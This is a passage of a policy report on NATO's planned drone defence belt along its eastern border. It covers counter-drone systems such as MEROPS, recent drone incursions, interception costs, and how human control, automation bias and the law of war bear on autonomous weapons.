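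The robots did well. Lt. Col. Andris Brūveris, who commanded the attackers, said in C4ISRNET's *Near Russian border, NATO grapples with ground robots in combat* (2026) that after two days of reconnaissance, his troops pushed back their opponents' flanks without coming into direct contact with them. He particularly liked the Ark-1, a small four-wheeled vehicle that can carry a 15-kilogram anti-tank mine into a position at more than 40 kilometres an hour. His troops used it to attack a defended roadblock and to scout up to 15 kilometres away, including when the wind was too strong for aerial drones.

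These machines were also remotely controlled. Soldiers needed only two or three days to learn to operate them, with advice from Ukrainian veterans.

The trial has limits as evidence. One side had a new weapon the other had never faced, and the published judgement comes from the commander who had it. Brūveris himself said the robots had surprised both battalions. The reports don't count the robots lost or the targets hit. Most importantly for EFDI, the robots helped the attackers. A Russian force could use the same small vehicles to blow gaps in the obstacles that the uncrewed zone depends on.

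Operators controlled the robots through Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. The most useful finding was that dense, boggy woodland interfered with the signal, so Brūveris had to plan his line of advance around the tree cover. The interference matters less in Ukraine's more open country. Ukrainian crews also use radio backups and airborne relays, but hills, trees and jamming can interrupt those as well.

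A private company can also withdraw the link. Sweijs and colleagues note that SpaceX restricted Ukraine's offensive use of Starlink and later cut off Russian forces. *Drone Warfare And Officer Training* cites an assumption that the cut-off reduced Russian capabilities by 20 to 40 percent. Even if the loss was half as large, an army that controls its robots through one provider's satellites should have another way to communicate with them.

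Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are heavily forested. Until ground robots can drive themselves through forest, operators will have to keep them to tracks and clearings where the signal is good. An attacker can find those places on a map and mine them first.

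## Defence against drones

NATO wants the part of EFDI that shoots down drones to be working first, in 2027. It is also the only part that allied forces already carry out against real intruders. Since September 2025, their fighter jets have destroyed drones over Poland, Romania and Lithuania. These cases involved only a few drones at a time in peacetime, so Ukraine's experience is a better guide to what happens when 200 arrive in one night.

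### From warning to interception

Suppose a propeller-driven Shahed flies towards a Romanian town at 180 kilometres an hour and a height of 100 metres. A radar beside the town detects it from 60 kilometres away, so the defenders have 20 minutes. A camera helps to rule out a false alarm. An officer then decides whether to fire and with what, and a crew launches the weapon. *Nato jets battle Russian drones over Europe as eastern-flank incursions escalate* (2026), an unsigned YAC News article, describes a false alarm on 6 September 2026, when Polish jets took off to meet a radar contact that turned out to be a flock of birds.

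If all this takes six minutes, the Shahed is still 42 kilometres away. An interceptor drone launched from the town at 300 kilometres an hour would meet it 26 kilometres from the town. If it missed, the crew could launch another and meet the Shahed at 16 kilometres.

Russia's newer jet-powered drones leave much less time. The Geran-4 has a top speed of about 500 kilometres an hour. If it flew equally low, it would be 10 kilometres from the town when the first interceptor took off, and the two would meet less than four kilometres from the town. There would be no time for a second attempt, and the wreckage could fall on the suburbs. For each minute saved on the decision, the Shahed would be three kilometres farther from the town when the interceptor took off, and the jet drone more than eight.

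### Five ways to stop a drone

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) recommends combining several methods. The table compares the main ones. The ranges are rough because models vary widely.

| Method | Usual reach | Price of one attempt | Weather | Danger to people below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Hundreds of metres to tens of kilometres | Almost nothing once the jammer is in place | Hardly matters | The drone may crash anywhere, and nearby aircraft and phones may lose signals |
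| Guns | 1 to 4 km | Tens to thousands of dollars | Radar-aimed guns work in fog, but gunners who aim by eye can't | Falling bullets, shell fragments and wreckage |
| Missiles | A few kilometres to over 100 | Tens of thousands of dollars to over $3 million | Radar-guided missiles work in most weather, but heat-seeking ones have trouble in cloud | Missiles that miss, and wreckage |
| Lasers | 1 km to a few kilometres | A few dollars of electricity | Fog, rain and cloud weaken the beam | Wreckage, and a beam that can blind pilots |
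| Interceptor drones | 10 to 30 km | $1,000 to $15,000 | Wind, ice and fog cause problems | Wreckage of two aircraft, perhaps with live explosives |

Lasers and guns are less economical than they look because their range is short. A gun that covers four kilometres can protect a power station but not a province, so a country needs a great many of them. Jamming is cheap and covers more ground, but it cannot stop a drone that navigates by camera, and it can divert other drones towards more dangerous places. Russian jamming has diverted Ukrainian drones towards critical infrastructure in the Baltic region, according to Kyiv Independent's *As Russian drone incursions escalate, NATO weighs costs of shooting back* (2026). Interceptor drones are the best compromise for a long border, though probably not on foggy nights.

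The law also restricts defence against drones. According to Chatham House's *A ‘Drone Wall’ is needed for Europe to defend* (2025), buying interception devices is much easier than legislating for their safe, rapid use. The European Commission found that some EU members have no national rules on countering drones, and that the operators of power plants and other critical sites usually have no authority to stop them. An airport that detects a drone may therefore have to wait for the police or the army to act.

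### What MEROPS automates

MEROPS uses radars, cameras and AI to detect and classify small drones, then sends each target to a local command post "for manual or automated decisions", as UNITED24 Media describes it. The interceptor can navigate without satellite signals and home in on a drone's radio emissions, its radar echo or its heat. Soldiers can also fly it with an Xbox controller, according to Defense News (2026).

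Detection, classification and the final chase are therefore largely automated, and the decision to fire can be automated too. It is unclear which setting Polish and Romanian crews use. Löwin's promise that people would make every decision to use force is easy to keep when one drone arrives every week or two, but would be harder during a mass attack. Ukraine's Bullet interceptor divides the work in a similar way. Its guidance system predicts the target's path, an operator wearing goggles confirms the target, and the system completes the interception. Operating it still takes a crew of four, even though the chase is automated.

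Polish, Romanian and American forces demonstrated the MEROPS counter-drone system at Nowa Dęba in Poland on 18 November 2025. UNITED24 Media reported that by January 2026 Romania had received the system and had trained crews to operate it. According to Großwald's *Romania Tests Merops Counter-Drone System at Capu Midia*, a test on the Black Sea coast covered detection, thermal-imaging targeting and engagement, and the defence minister afterwards expected the system to be operational "within days".

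MEROPS has intercepted more than 1,000 Shahed-type drones in Ukraine since mid-2024, Defense News reported. EurAsian Times credits it with destroying 40 percent of Russia's Shaheds. That cannot be true of the whole war, because Russia launched 6,663 drones in April 2026 alone, but it may refer to one sector or a short period. The miss rate matters more to a buyer, and the Pentagon has not published a success rate for the system's use in the Middle East. Performance also depends on the weather, sensor quality and the size of the attack, according to UAS Vision's *NATO Deploys AI-Powered Merops System to Counter Russian Drone Threats*.

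### Poland, September 2025

On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine. The National's *Europe to roll out drone shield next year* (2025) puts the number at 19, while DroneXL (2026) puts it above 20. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that allied forces had shot down three and probably a fourth. Fighters, including Dutch F-35s, shot them down with air-to-air missiles. It was the first known time in the war that NATO aircraft had fired at Russian drones over allied territory.

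So the defenders destroyed between one in seven and one in five of the drones. They did not try to shoot down every one, so this fraction does not measure how often their shots hit. Polish commanders said they had destroyed drones that posed a threat, and many of the others were Gerberas, cheap decoys made of foam and plywood. But a defence that lets most drones fly on until they crash works only if the attacker has sent them without explosives.

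A missile from one of the fighters hit the roof of a house, DroneXL reports, causing the worst damage to a home that night. The episode was a success in that allied aircraft found and hit small targets in the dark at short notice, but it used some of the most expensive aircraft in Europe against some of the cheapest drones in the war.

NATO launched Eastern Sentry two days later, with support from France, Germany, Britain and Denmark, according to Axios' *Romania 2nd NATO nation in a week to report Russian drone* (2025). The operation puts fighters, ground- and sea-based air defences, mobile radars and surveillance aircraft under one command structure. A NATO officer quoted in Chomsky's *NATO’s Eastern Sentry strengthens air defence posture on Eastern Flank* described it as a shift from "an air policing mindset to an air defence mindset". In air policing, jets identify an intruder and escort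 it out. This works when a Russian pilot is willing to leave, but not against a drone that nobody is flying.

### From escorting drones to shooting them down

Practice changed more slowly than thinking about drone defence. On 29 May 2026 a Russian drone crashed into a ten-storey block of flats in the Romanian city of Galați. It injured a mother and her 14-year-old son, the first civilians hurt by a drone incursion on NATO soil, according to DroneXL. According to OPB's *Russian drone launched against Ukraine crashes in Romania, injuring 2* (2026), a Romanian general said the crash was "not an attack from Russia against Romania", but the government asked NATO to transfer counter-drone equipment faster.

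In late July, Romania shot down three drones in three days (ABC News, *Romania scrambles F-16 jets and downs a suspected Russian drone*, 2026). One had come within 100 kilometres of Bucharest, according to CEPA (2026), a Washington think tank. Euromaidan Press' *More than 100 drones detected near Romania in four days* (2026) reported that by mid-August Romanian forces had moved from escorting drones to destroying those that entered the country's airspace.

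Counts of drone incursions into Romania differ widely. CEPA cites the defence ministry's figure of 18 between January and 26 July. Defence Matters' *Russian Drone Incursions Put NATO’s South-Eastern Flank Under Sustained Pressure* (2026) gives a later total of 24, against nine in all of 2025, and says that aircraft took off 43 times. DroneXL reports more than 40 incursions in the first half of the year, but that number may include cases where jets took off and no drone crossed the border, so the ministry's figure is probably more accurate. Even by the ministry's count, the rate of incursions more than doubled from 2025.

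Two incidents in September showed what fighters can and cannot do against drones. On 10 September a Geran-4 entered Romania at 16:37, YAC News reported. Two Spanish F-18s took off four minutes after radar detected it and followed it without firing. Radar lost contact at 17:02, and the drone crashed in Moldova. The jets' base is about 300 kilometres from where the drone was flying, so the pilots probably had only a few minutes to identify it and find a safe place to shoot. Five days later, NATO jets destroyed a drone over Lithuania for the first time.

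In November, NATO jets again tried to shoot down a drone over Lithuania and failed twice, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026). Four drones and dozens of suspected weather balloons had approached from Belarus that night. Small, slow drones are hard for fighters to shoot down because the jets cannot fly slowly enough to stay behind them, and the drones give off little heat and reflect little radar.

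In the most serious incident of the autumn, two Russian missiles and a suspected drone fell in Poland near the Ukrainian border on 20 November, according to Mediafax's *Alertă în Polonia* (2026). Later accounts put the number of missiles at three. NATO held an emergency meeting and sent the AWACS aircraft now monitoring Polish airspace. On the night the allies met, another drone crossed the border. Polish commanders authorised shooting it down but held fire after it turned east, because shooting might have endangered civilians, according to ABC News' *Russian drone flies into Poland during overnight strikes on Ukraine, Warsaw says* (2026).

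That was probably the right decision for a single drone that was leaving. It also shows that better radar and quicker permission do not determine where the wreckage will land. *Top U.S. Air Force Officer In Europe Implementing New NATO Air Defense* (Altman, 2026) reported that NATO had already begun to adapt its air defence plans in September. Still, after a year of MEROPS deliveries and Eastern Sentry patrols, Romania is asking the alliance for more counter-drone and surveillance equipment (UNITED24 Media, *Romania Asks NATO for More Counter-Drone Defenses After Repeated Russian Airspace Breaches*), so the present cover must be thin.

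### The price of a kill

If an interceptor costs $c$ and has a probability $p$ of destroying its target, the average cost of each kill is

$$C = \frac{c}{p}$$

The prices in the next table come from Defense News, except for the price of the fighter's missile. That is the round figure of 1 million given by Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, in Briefly's *EU to move forward with plans for drone wall amid Russian incursions*, and is treated here as dollars. The chances of success are illustrative.

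| Interceptor | Price | Cost per kill at 25% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $2,200 |
| MEROPS | $15,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $16,700 |
| Fighter's missile | $1 million | $4 million | $2 million | $1.1 million |
| Patriot | $3 million | $12 million | $6 million | $3.3 million |

Whether MEROPS is cheaper than its target depends on the price of a Shahed, and estimates differ. EurAsian Times puts it at $25,000 to $35,000. At $30,000, MEROPS breaks even if half its interceptors hit. American officials quoted in Forces News' *Bang for your buck* said the interceptor costs about a tenth as much as a Shahed, which implies a Shahed price near $145,000. The same article compares Russian losses of more than $200 million with $15 million worth of interceptors, a ratio of over 13 to 1. But $15 million buys about 1,030 interceptors,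 and the article credits them with just over 1,000 kills. The ratio therefore assumes that almost every interceptor hit its target, which is hard to believe of any weapon.

Comparing the two prices helps show which side will run out of money first in a long war. For a single shot, a commander should compare the interceptor's price with the damage the drone would do. Suppose one unstopped drone in four would cause $2 million of damage and the others none. The expected damage from each drone is then $500,000, so a MEROPS interceptor is worth firing even if it hits only one time in ten. A million-dollar missile costs more than the expected damage, even if it never misses. Governments would ignore this calculation if the drone were heading for a block of flats, because lives would be at risk.

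The supply of interceptors can matter more than their price. The Pentagon used hundreds of Patriot missiles against Iranian Shaheds in 2026 and depleted a stock that Ukraine needs for its defence. It then bought 13,000 MEROPS interceptors in eight days. At $15,000 each, the whole order cost about as much as 65 Patriots.

The simple formula also assumes that a crew fires one interceptor at a time and fires again only after a miss. Against a fast drone, there may be time for only one salvo. Three MEROPS interceptors launched together, each with a 50 percent chance of a hit, would destroy the drone 87.5 percent of the time, but the average cost per kill would rise from $30,000 to about $51,000. Decoys raise that cost further, as they do in attacks on tanks.

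Radars, vehicles and crews add to this cost. In January 2026 Poland signed a €3.5 billion contract for SAN, a system of 18 batteries with guns of three calibres. If SAN shot down 1,000 drones in its lifetime, the equipment alone would cost €3.5 million per drone. If it shot down 100,000, that would fall to €35,000. Air defence against drones will therefore look very expensive in peacetime, even if the interceptors are cheap, and governments have to judge its cost by how many drones it might have to shoot down in the war they want to prevent.

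Stanislav Gryshyn, co-founder of the Ukrainian company General Cherry, told Military Times that an army facing 60 Shaheds at once needs "$2,000 systems, not $15,000 complexes", Defense News reported. Gryshyn sells the cheaper kind, but the size of Russian attacks supports his point. Lithuania's first order, in April 2026, was for 48 MEROPS interceptors, which would stop about 24 drones at a 50 percent success rate. Russia sent an average of 222 drones a night against Ukraine that month.

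### What Ukraine's interception rates show

Ukraine stopped roughly 90 percent of incoming drones in March 2026, according to Defense News. This is the best evidence that a country can defend itself against mass raids at an affordable cost. The figure covers the whole defence, which may make several attempts at each drone, and it includes drones diverted by jamming, so it cannot be read as the success rate of a single interceptor. At April's rate of attack, stopping 90 percent would still let 22 drones through every night.

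Jet drones have made the task harder. Zoria (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* that the interception rate against them had only just reached 55 percent in September. Ukraine's air force said it stopped 45 of 64 jet drones (70 percent) and 28 of 32 other drones (88 percent) on the night of 23 to 24 November. One night is too small a sample to show whether this is a lasting improvement. The mix of drones is worrying because two thirds of that raid were jets, and Zelensky says Russia plans to spend heavily on more of them in 2027.

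If a European army buys interceptors for today's Shaheds, most of its targets in 2028 could fly faster than its interceptors. The Bullet interceptor flies at 300 kilometres an hour, so it can hit a drone flying at 500 kilometres an hour only if its crew launches it from ahead of the drone. That makes early warning more important, as well as launch sites spread along the drones' likely routes.

### The drone wall

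Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for a "drone wall" in September 2025. On 26 September, defence ministers from ten EU countries discussed it with Ukraine's defence minister, with NATO attending as an observer. The ministers treated the wall as part of Eastern Flank Watch, the EU's wider border project, according to European Pravda's *Kubilius on drone wall on EU's eastern border* (2025).

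France, Germany, Italy and Spain objected that the idea overlooked their airports and energy sites, the Kyiv Independent reported. The Commission widened the project to the whole EU and renamed it the European Drone Defence Initiative. It is meant to detect, track and neutralise drones and to be able to strike targets on the ground. The detection system is due by the end of 2026 and interception by the end of 2027 (The Brussels Times' *European Commission wants drone defence system by end of 2027*).

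One criticism prompted by the name "wall" is that a continuous barrier would cost too much. The EU's eastern border is about 4,000 kilometres long. If one of Poland's SAN batteries could cover 20 kilometres, a generous estimate for guns, a single line along the whole border, with no defences behind it, would need 200 batteries and cost about €39 billion. That is about as much as all the NATO allies together have promised to spend on counter-drone equipment over five years.

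The other criticism is that some drones would get through the wall. Even Ukraine's defences, which are hundreds of kilometres deep, let some through every night. Defences along the border would also not stop drones launched inside the EU. Ulrike Franke, a drone specialist at the European Council on Foreign Relations, told IP Quarterly that the drones seen near airports such as Copenhagen's generally do not come from Russia or Belarus.

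In The Baltic Times' *Commission's action plan helps reduce drone threat*, Kubilius answers that the Commission wants "a multi-layered shield" rather than a line. The action plan likewise describes linked sensors, command software and several kinds of weapon across the EU. Although this does not establish who will buy the equipment, it is a fair reply to both criticisms, because a layered defence can concentrate on cities, power stations and likely routes and accept gaps elsewhere.

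Progress has been slow for that reason. The Recursive's *The Drone Wall Test* explains that many governments regard defence as a national task best handled through NATO. Drafts of an EU summit statement in autumn 2025 left out the endorsement the Commission wanted (Daily Sabah's *EU power struggle imperils drone wall, other defense projects*). DroneXL (2025) reported in October that the initiative was struggling to find dedicated funding beyond the EU's defence loans. Governments approved the EU's joint drone and border projects only in September 2026. The EU plans to spend €200 million from the European Defence Fund on drone and counter-drone research over two years, and it has offered €250 million for border security, including drones and counter-drone systems. Together these sums equal an eighth of the price of SAN.

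In July 2026 Franke called the EU's drone defences "largely missing in action". There was no continuous detection and interception line, and no plan for one. Kubilius promised an initial capacity by the end of the year. Less than a month remains, and the most likely way to meet that deadline is to count national systems such as SAN. Poland also wants SAN in initial service by then and is paying for it partly with EU loans. Counting it would slightly overstate the EU's achievement, but soldiers in eastern Poland would have the guns whether or not the EU counted them.

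### Who does what

NATO commands the allied air defence of Europe, and through Eastern Sentry it decides where jets and radars go. The EU has no air defence forces, but it lends money, supports factories and research, and can write civilian rules, such as registration requirements for drones heavier than 100 grams. Chris Kremidas-Courtney of the European Policy Centre told DW that the EU's action plan was serious but much of it was regulatory rather than operational. The focus on regulation is less of a weakness given the EU's role, because an airport gains little from buying a jammer if it has no legal authority to stop a drone.

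NATO and the EU overlap more in testing and buying. NATO Allied Command Transformation runs counter-drone trials in three-month cycles. At the first, in Romania in April 2026, companies tried their equipment against drones that imitated Russian models and tactics, according to the command's *Layered Counter-UAS Initiative*. The European Commission is setting up a counter-drone centre with its own test programme and plans voluntary joint purchasing for critical sites.

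NATO (2026) opened its own marketplace first, on 5 November, letting members order approved counter-drone systems without another tender. It offers 16 products from five companies, under 18-month contracts so that newer equipment can replace them (The Brussels Times' *NATO launches counter-drone tech marketplace to fast-track new defence capacities* (2026)). All the products have already been deployed in allied countries and in Ukraine. The marketplace should shorten the kind of delay that has held up Germany's loitering munitions.

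NATO has set aside €3.1 million for further tests of the 16 products. That is less than €200,000 for each, about the price of a dozen MEROPS interceptors, and will not pay for many trials against fast drones, in fog or under jamming. The allies have pledged more than $40 billion for counter-drone equipment over the next five years. Spending a slightly larger share on testing would help them avoid buying interceptors that are too slow.

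## Human control, targeting errors and the law

NATO's interceptors shoot down drones, which carry no people, so a mistake about the target usually costs only money. Weapons in the rest of EFDI's uncrewed zone would attack crewed vehicles and soldiers on foot, in a border region where civilians live. NATO officials promise that people will decide on those attacks. The protection this gives depends on what a person can learn about the target before the weapon strikes, and on what the weapon does if nobody responds.

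### One attack under two kinds of control

Suppose a loitering munition is circling over a road in eastern Lithuania when its software detects a vehicle a kilometre away and labels it a Russian troop carrier. Flying at 100 kilometres an hour, the munition could hit the vehicle in 36 seconds.

With a human in the loop, the drone sends an image to its operator and keeps circling. The operator checks the map of friendly units, looks for civilians nearby and perhaps calls the battalion that holds the road. These checks take two minutes. The drone attacks only if the operator approves.

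With a human on the loop, the drone reports the vehicle, begins its approach at once and attacks unless the operator stops it. The video arrives two seconds late and the drone cannot turn away in the last few seconds, so the operator has about 30 seconds for the same checks.

A supervised drone, which strikes unless its operator vetoes the attack, will go ahead if the operator is busy, confused or dead, whereas a drone that needs approval will do nothing. Jamming has the same effect because it cuts the link to the operator. The main military objection to requiring approval is that it makes a drone useless once the link fails. A supervised drone that loses its link becomes an autonomous weapon unless its software makes it break off the attack. A parliament that wants to know how much control soldiers will have in practice should therefore ask what the drone does when it loses its link.

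### When approval becomes a formality

Ukraine's Avengers software searches video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, but people still validate the targets, according to The Cipher Brief. If each check takes two minutes, validating 12,000 targets takes 400 hours, which an army can manage with ten people working full time for a week.

Targets would arrive less evenly in an invasion. If 500 vehicles cross the border in an hour and four officers share the approvals, each officer must judge 125 vehicles, with less than 29 seconds for each. Giving every vehicle two minutes would take 17 officers. Seventeen trained officers are cheap compared with the thousands of drones that EFDI needs, so a shortage of officers would be a poor reason to automate the decision, and broken radio links would be a better one.

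More time helps only if operators are willing to disagree with the software. University of Edinburgh professor Andrew Hoskins called the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, because operators almost always face pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI. His claim is too sweeping, since Ukrainian soldiers have caught at least one dangerous misidentification, but experiments support the general concern about deference to AI.

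### Experiments on overreliance

"Automation bias" is psychologists' term for relying on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. It leads people to miss things because the machine raised no alarm, or to follow advice that is wrong.

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer that alerted them to events. When the computer failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

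*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries on a military task. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

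Armies that plan to train drone operators in a day may teach them just enough to make them overconfident. The experiment measured general knowledge of AI, though, and a short course on one weapon's typical mistakes might work much better.

Soldiers may also differ from the public. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 finished. They were less prone to bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education, and they trusted the algorithm more appropriately. This is encouraging, but the cadets were volunteers answering a survey that took about 12 minutes, and a tired reservist under fire may do worse. The study also cannot show that the cadets' training caused the difference.

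Better software can also weaken the human check. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose software picks the wrong target in 5 percent of cases and an alert operator catches four fifths of the mistakes, so that 1 percent of attacks are wrong. If an update cuts the software's error rate to 1 percent, but the operator relaxes and catches only a fifth of the mistakes, the share of wrong attacks falls only to 0.8 percent.

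Excessive trust contributed to two accidents in 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in an organisation that favoured automatic settings. Excessive distrust can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Operators therefore need practice with the system's particular errors, including exercises with deliberately introduced software errors, rather than instructions to trust it less.

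### Who may fire in the uncrewed zone

Löwin promised that any use of lethal weapons would "always be under human responsibility", according to AFP's *NATO wants 'automated' defences along borders with Russia* (2026). This is weaker than a promise that a person will approve each attack. A commander who lays a minefield, for example, is responsible for it even though nobody approves each explosion.

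Major Ben Schiff of the US Army, the product manager for EFDI's data backbone, said "the humans are deciding what the drone does", but they need not fly it because "we don't have a million pilots" (TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders*). The drones would wait and watch, and bring each possible strike to an operator. This would keep a human in the loop, with one person responsible for many drones.

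The officers also acknowledge that the question is unsettled. The technical gaps that Rosenberg described to Manea as solvable include "autonomy authorities", presumably the permissions for what a weapon may do by itself. That gap is mostly a matter of policy, which engineers cannot decide for a parliament.

Gent acknowledged that allies also differ on whether autonomous sensors may fire weapons at all. He said that peacetime drone incursions were forcing more governments to consider the question, C4ISRNET reported. Applying the stricter country's rule to every shared attack would limit the whole zone to the pace of its most cautious member, while applying the looser rule could let that member's sensors trigger attacks that its own law forbids.

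A likely compromise is to let sensors trigger weapons against incoming drones over agreed areas, but require a person's approval to fire on any target with people in it. The agreement would have to name the post that gives approval, and a deputy in case the link to that post fails. The country that fires would still have to satisfy itself that the target was lawful, even if a neighbour had identified it.

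### What the published rules allow

In 2021 NATO adopted six general principles for the responsible use of AI. One of them, governability, calls for the ability to detect unintended behaviour and to switch a system off. The principles do not specify whether a person must approve an attack, and each member sets its own weapons policy.

Britain's 2022 policy is probably the most permissive of the four national positions compared here. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but setting limits before launch can meet this requirement. The defence ministry argued that constant supervision could constrain weapons unnecessarily, for example when a ship must stop very fast missiles. Germany rejects lethal autonomous weapons beyond human control. The French defence ministry's ethics committee proposed in 2021 that France renounce fully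 autonomous lethal weapons but accept some autonomous functions under a commander's control, and the government has kept to that distinction. The Netherlands wants to prohibit weapons without meaningful human control. Its official advisers place this control in a "wider loop", which includes choosing the target and planning the attack as well as the final seconds of the attack.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack any tank it finds in a five-by-five-kilometre square during the next half hour. Britain's policy seems to allow this, as does the Dutch approach if the commander knows the area well. French and German officials could defend it because a person set the limits, or reject it because nobody chose the particular tank. All four countries oppose a weapon that nobody controls, but they are much less clear about one that a person controls only at the start, which is the kind EFDI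 would need most under heavy jamming.

The European Defence Fund's 2021 regulation bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over the choice and engagement of targets in strikes against humans. It still allows funding for early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures. The rule covers only projects that the Fund supports, so a government may develop such a weapon at its own expense. It also leaves room for dispute about whether a strike on a tank is a strike against the people inside.

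The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sold the same recognition software to a police force would have to comply with the act for that use. Military weapons therefore remain subject to national rules and the law of war.

### How weapons attack the wrong target

The main legal rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. All eight countries in EFDI's first group have joined it. The United States has not, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law. The principle of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives, and anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Required precautions include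 doing everything feasible to verify the target, and cancelling the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. A person does not have to approve every attack under these rules, but somebody has to make the judgements they require at some point.

Civilian vehicles would be the most common source of error in the first days of an invasion. Suppose 1,000 cars and vans are fleeing west while 50 military vehicles follow the same roads. If the software recognises 95 percent of the military vehicles and mislabels 2 percent of the civilian ones, it flags about 48 military vehicles and 20 civilian ones, so almost three in ten of its targets are civilian. The same software makes almost none of these mistakes once civilians have left the area, so an early evacuation could protect people better than a new algorithm.

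Friendly troops are at risk because both sides may use the same equipment. Ukrainian units fight in captured Russian tanks, and several eastern NATO members still have Soviet-designed vehicles, so a vehicle's shape does not show whose it is. People are even harder to identify. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Nover, in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian, but nobody died because a person noticed the error. Bondar said that false positives were far too common for the armed forces to trust full autonomy, and that Ukraine kept people in control more for safety than for ethical reasons. The software has improved since Bondar spoke in 2025, but soldiers in muddy uniforms are still hard to tell apart.

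The law also protects soldiers who clearly surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands still wears the same uniform, so software that only recognises soldiers would keep attacking him. Developers could train it to recognise raised hands, but attackers might then fake surrender to get close, which is a war crime. Dealing with that deception requires the kind of judgement that software handles worst.

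Even a system that recognises targets perfectly can strike the wrong building if its target data is outdated. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The planners had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military office, and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved there. No AI was involved, and several people had approved the target. If planners put a wrong location into a drone's list of targets, an operator who sees only a roof on the screen has little chance of noticing the error.

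Proportionality is harder to automate than distinction, because the value of destroying a truck depends on the commander's plan, which the sensor image does not show. A commander can make part of the judgement in advance by forbidding attacks within, say, 200 metres of a building. But this limit would apply even if the building were an empty barn, and it would not protect a family walking through a forest.

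The duty to cancel an attack is the hardest legal duty to meet when a drone has lost its link. A Virtus drone can stay in the air for 90 minutes, long enough for refugees to arrive on a road that was empty at launch. Artillery shells can't be recalled either, and artillery is lawful, but a shell usually lands within a minute or so. An expiry time of ten minutes after the last contact would leave less time for the situation on the ground to change, but it would waste some drones.

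### Testing a weapon that keeps changing

Additional Protocol I also requires states to check whether using a new weapon would break the law. Lawyers can review a type of shell once, because every shell of that type behaves the same way, but an update to recognition software can change which objects a drone attacks.

A test without any errors proves less than it seems to. If a weapon makes no mistakes in $n$ independent trials, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence only that its error rate is below roughly

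$$\frac{3}{n}$$

Testers need about 300 trials without a mistake to show that fewer than 1 percent of attacks go wrong, and about 3,000 to show that fewer than 0.1 percent do. Even a 1 percent error rate would mean five wrong attacks in a battle with 500. If developers change the software every three weeks, testing each version 300 times would require more than 14 trials a day. Live flights at that pace would be very expensive.

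Testers can run most trials in minutes by feeding recorded video to the software. But 300 pictures of one tank in one field are closer to a single trial than to 300. Recordings also cannot include disguises the enemy has not yet invented, so the results measure performance only against past conditions. Laboratory scores can justify admitting a weapon to a field trial or, if they are poor, grounding it.

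Governments could reduce the problem by keeping a system's operating limits fixed while its recognition software changes. Lawyers would approve limits on the area, duration, types of target and behaviour after a lost link, and no update could alter them. After each update, testers would check the recognition software against a stored library of buses, ambulances, friendly vehicles and surrendering soldiers. This would catch an update that improves recognition of tanks but worsens recognition of ambulances. It would not reveal errors caused by new enemy deception, so units would also have to report errors quickly and stop using a faulty version.

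Diplomats have struggled to agree on even the general requirement. At a January 2026 consultation on a draft UN text, some participants complained that wording on predictability, traceability and reliability had been removed, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks.

### The case for strict limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. For all others, it would limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use. Its main argument is that users of autonomous weapons probably do not know who or what the weapons will hit, or when and where, and so cannot properly apply the law. It also warns that the weapons will spread to armed groups and criminals.

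Much of EFDI could operate within these limits. Its targets would include tanks and artillery, in a belt of known depth, during an invasion. The limits would hardly affect interceptors that hit only other drones. Russian infiltrators on foot would be more difficult, because under the Red Cross proposal a person would have to choose each of those targets, and Ukraine's drone belt has been weakest against infiltration. But software is also most likely to confuse a soldier with a farmer in these cases, so the prohibition applies where the danger to civilians is greatest.

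Campaigners argue that time is short. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points to autonomous weapons in Ukraine, and to reports linking other military AI to harm to civilians in Iran and Gaza. The Gaza case shows how easily people can blame the wrong part of the process. Early reports claimed that Israeli operators had only seconds to check targets from a program called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the program's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, requiring human approval would have changed little, because people had set that level.

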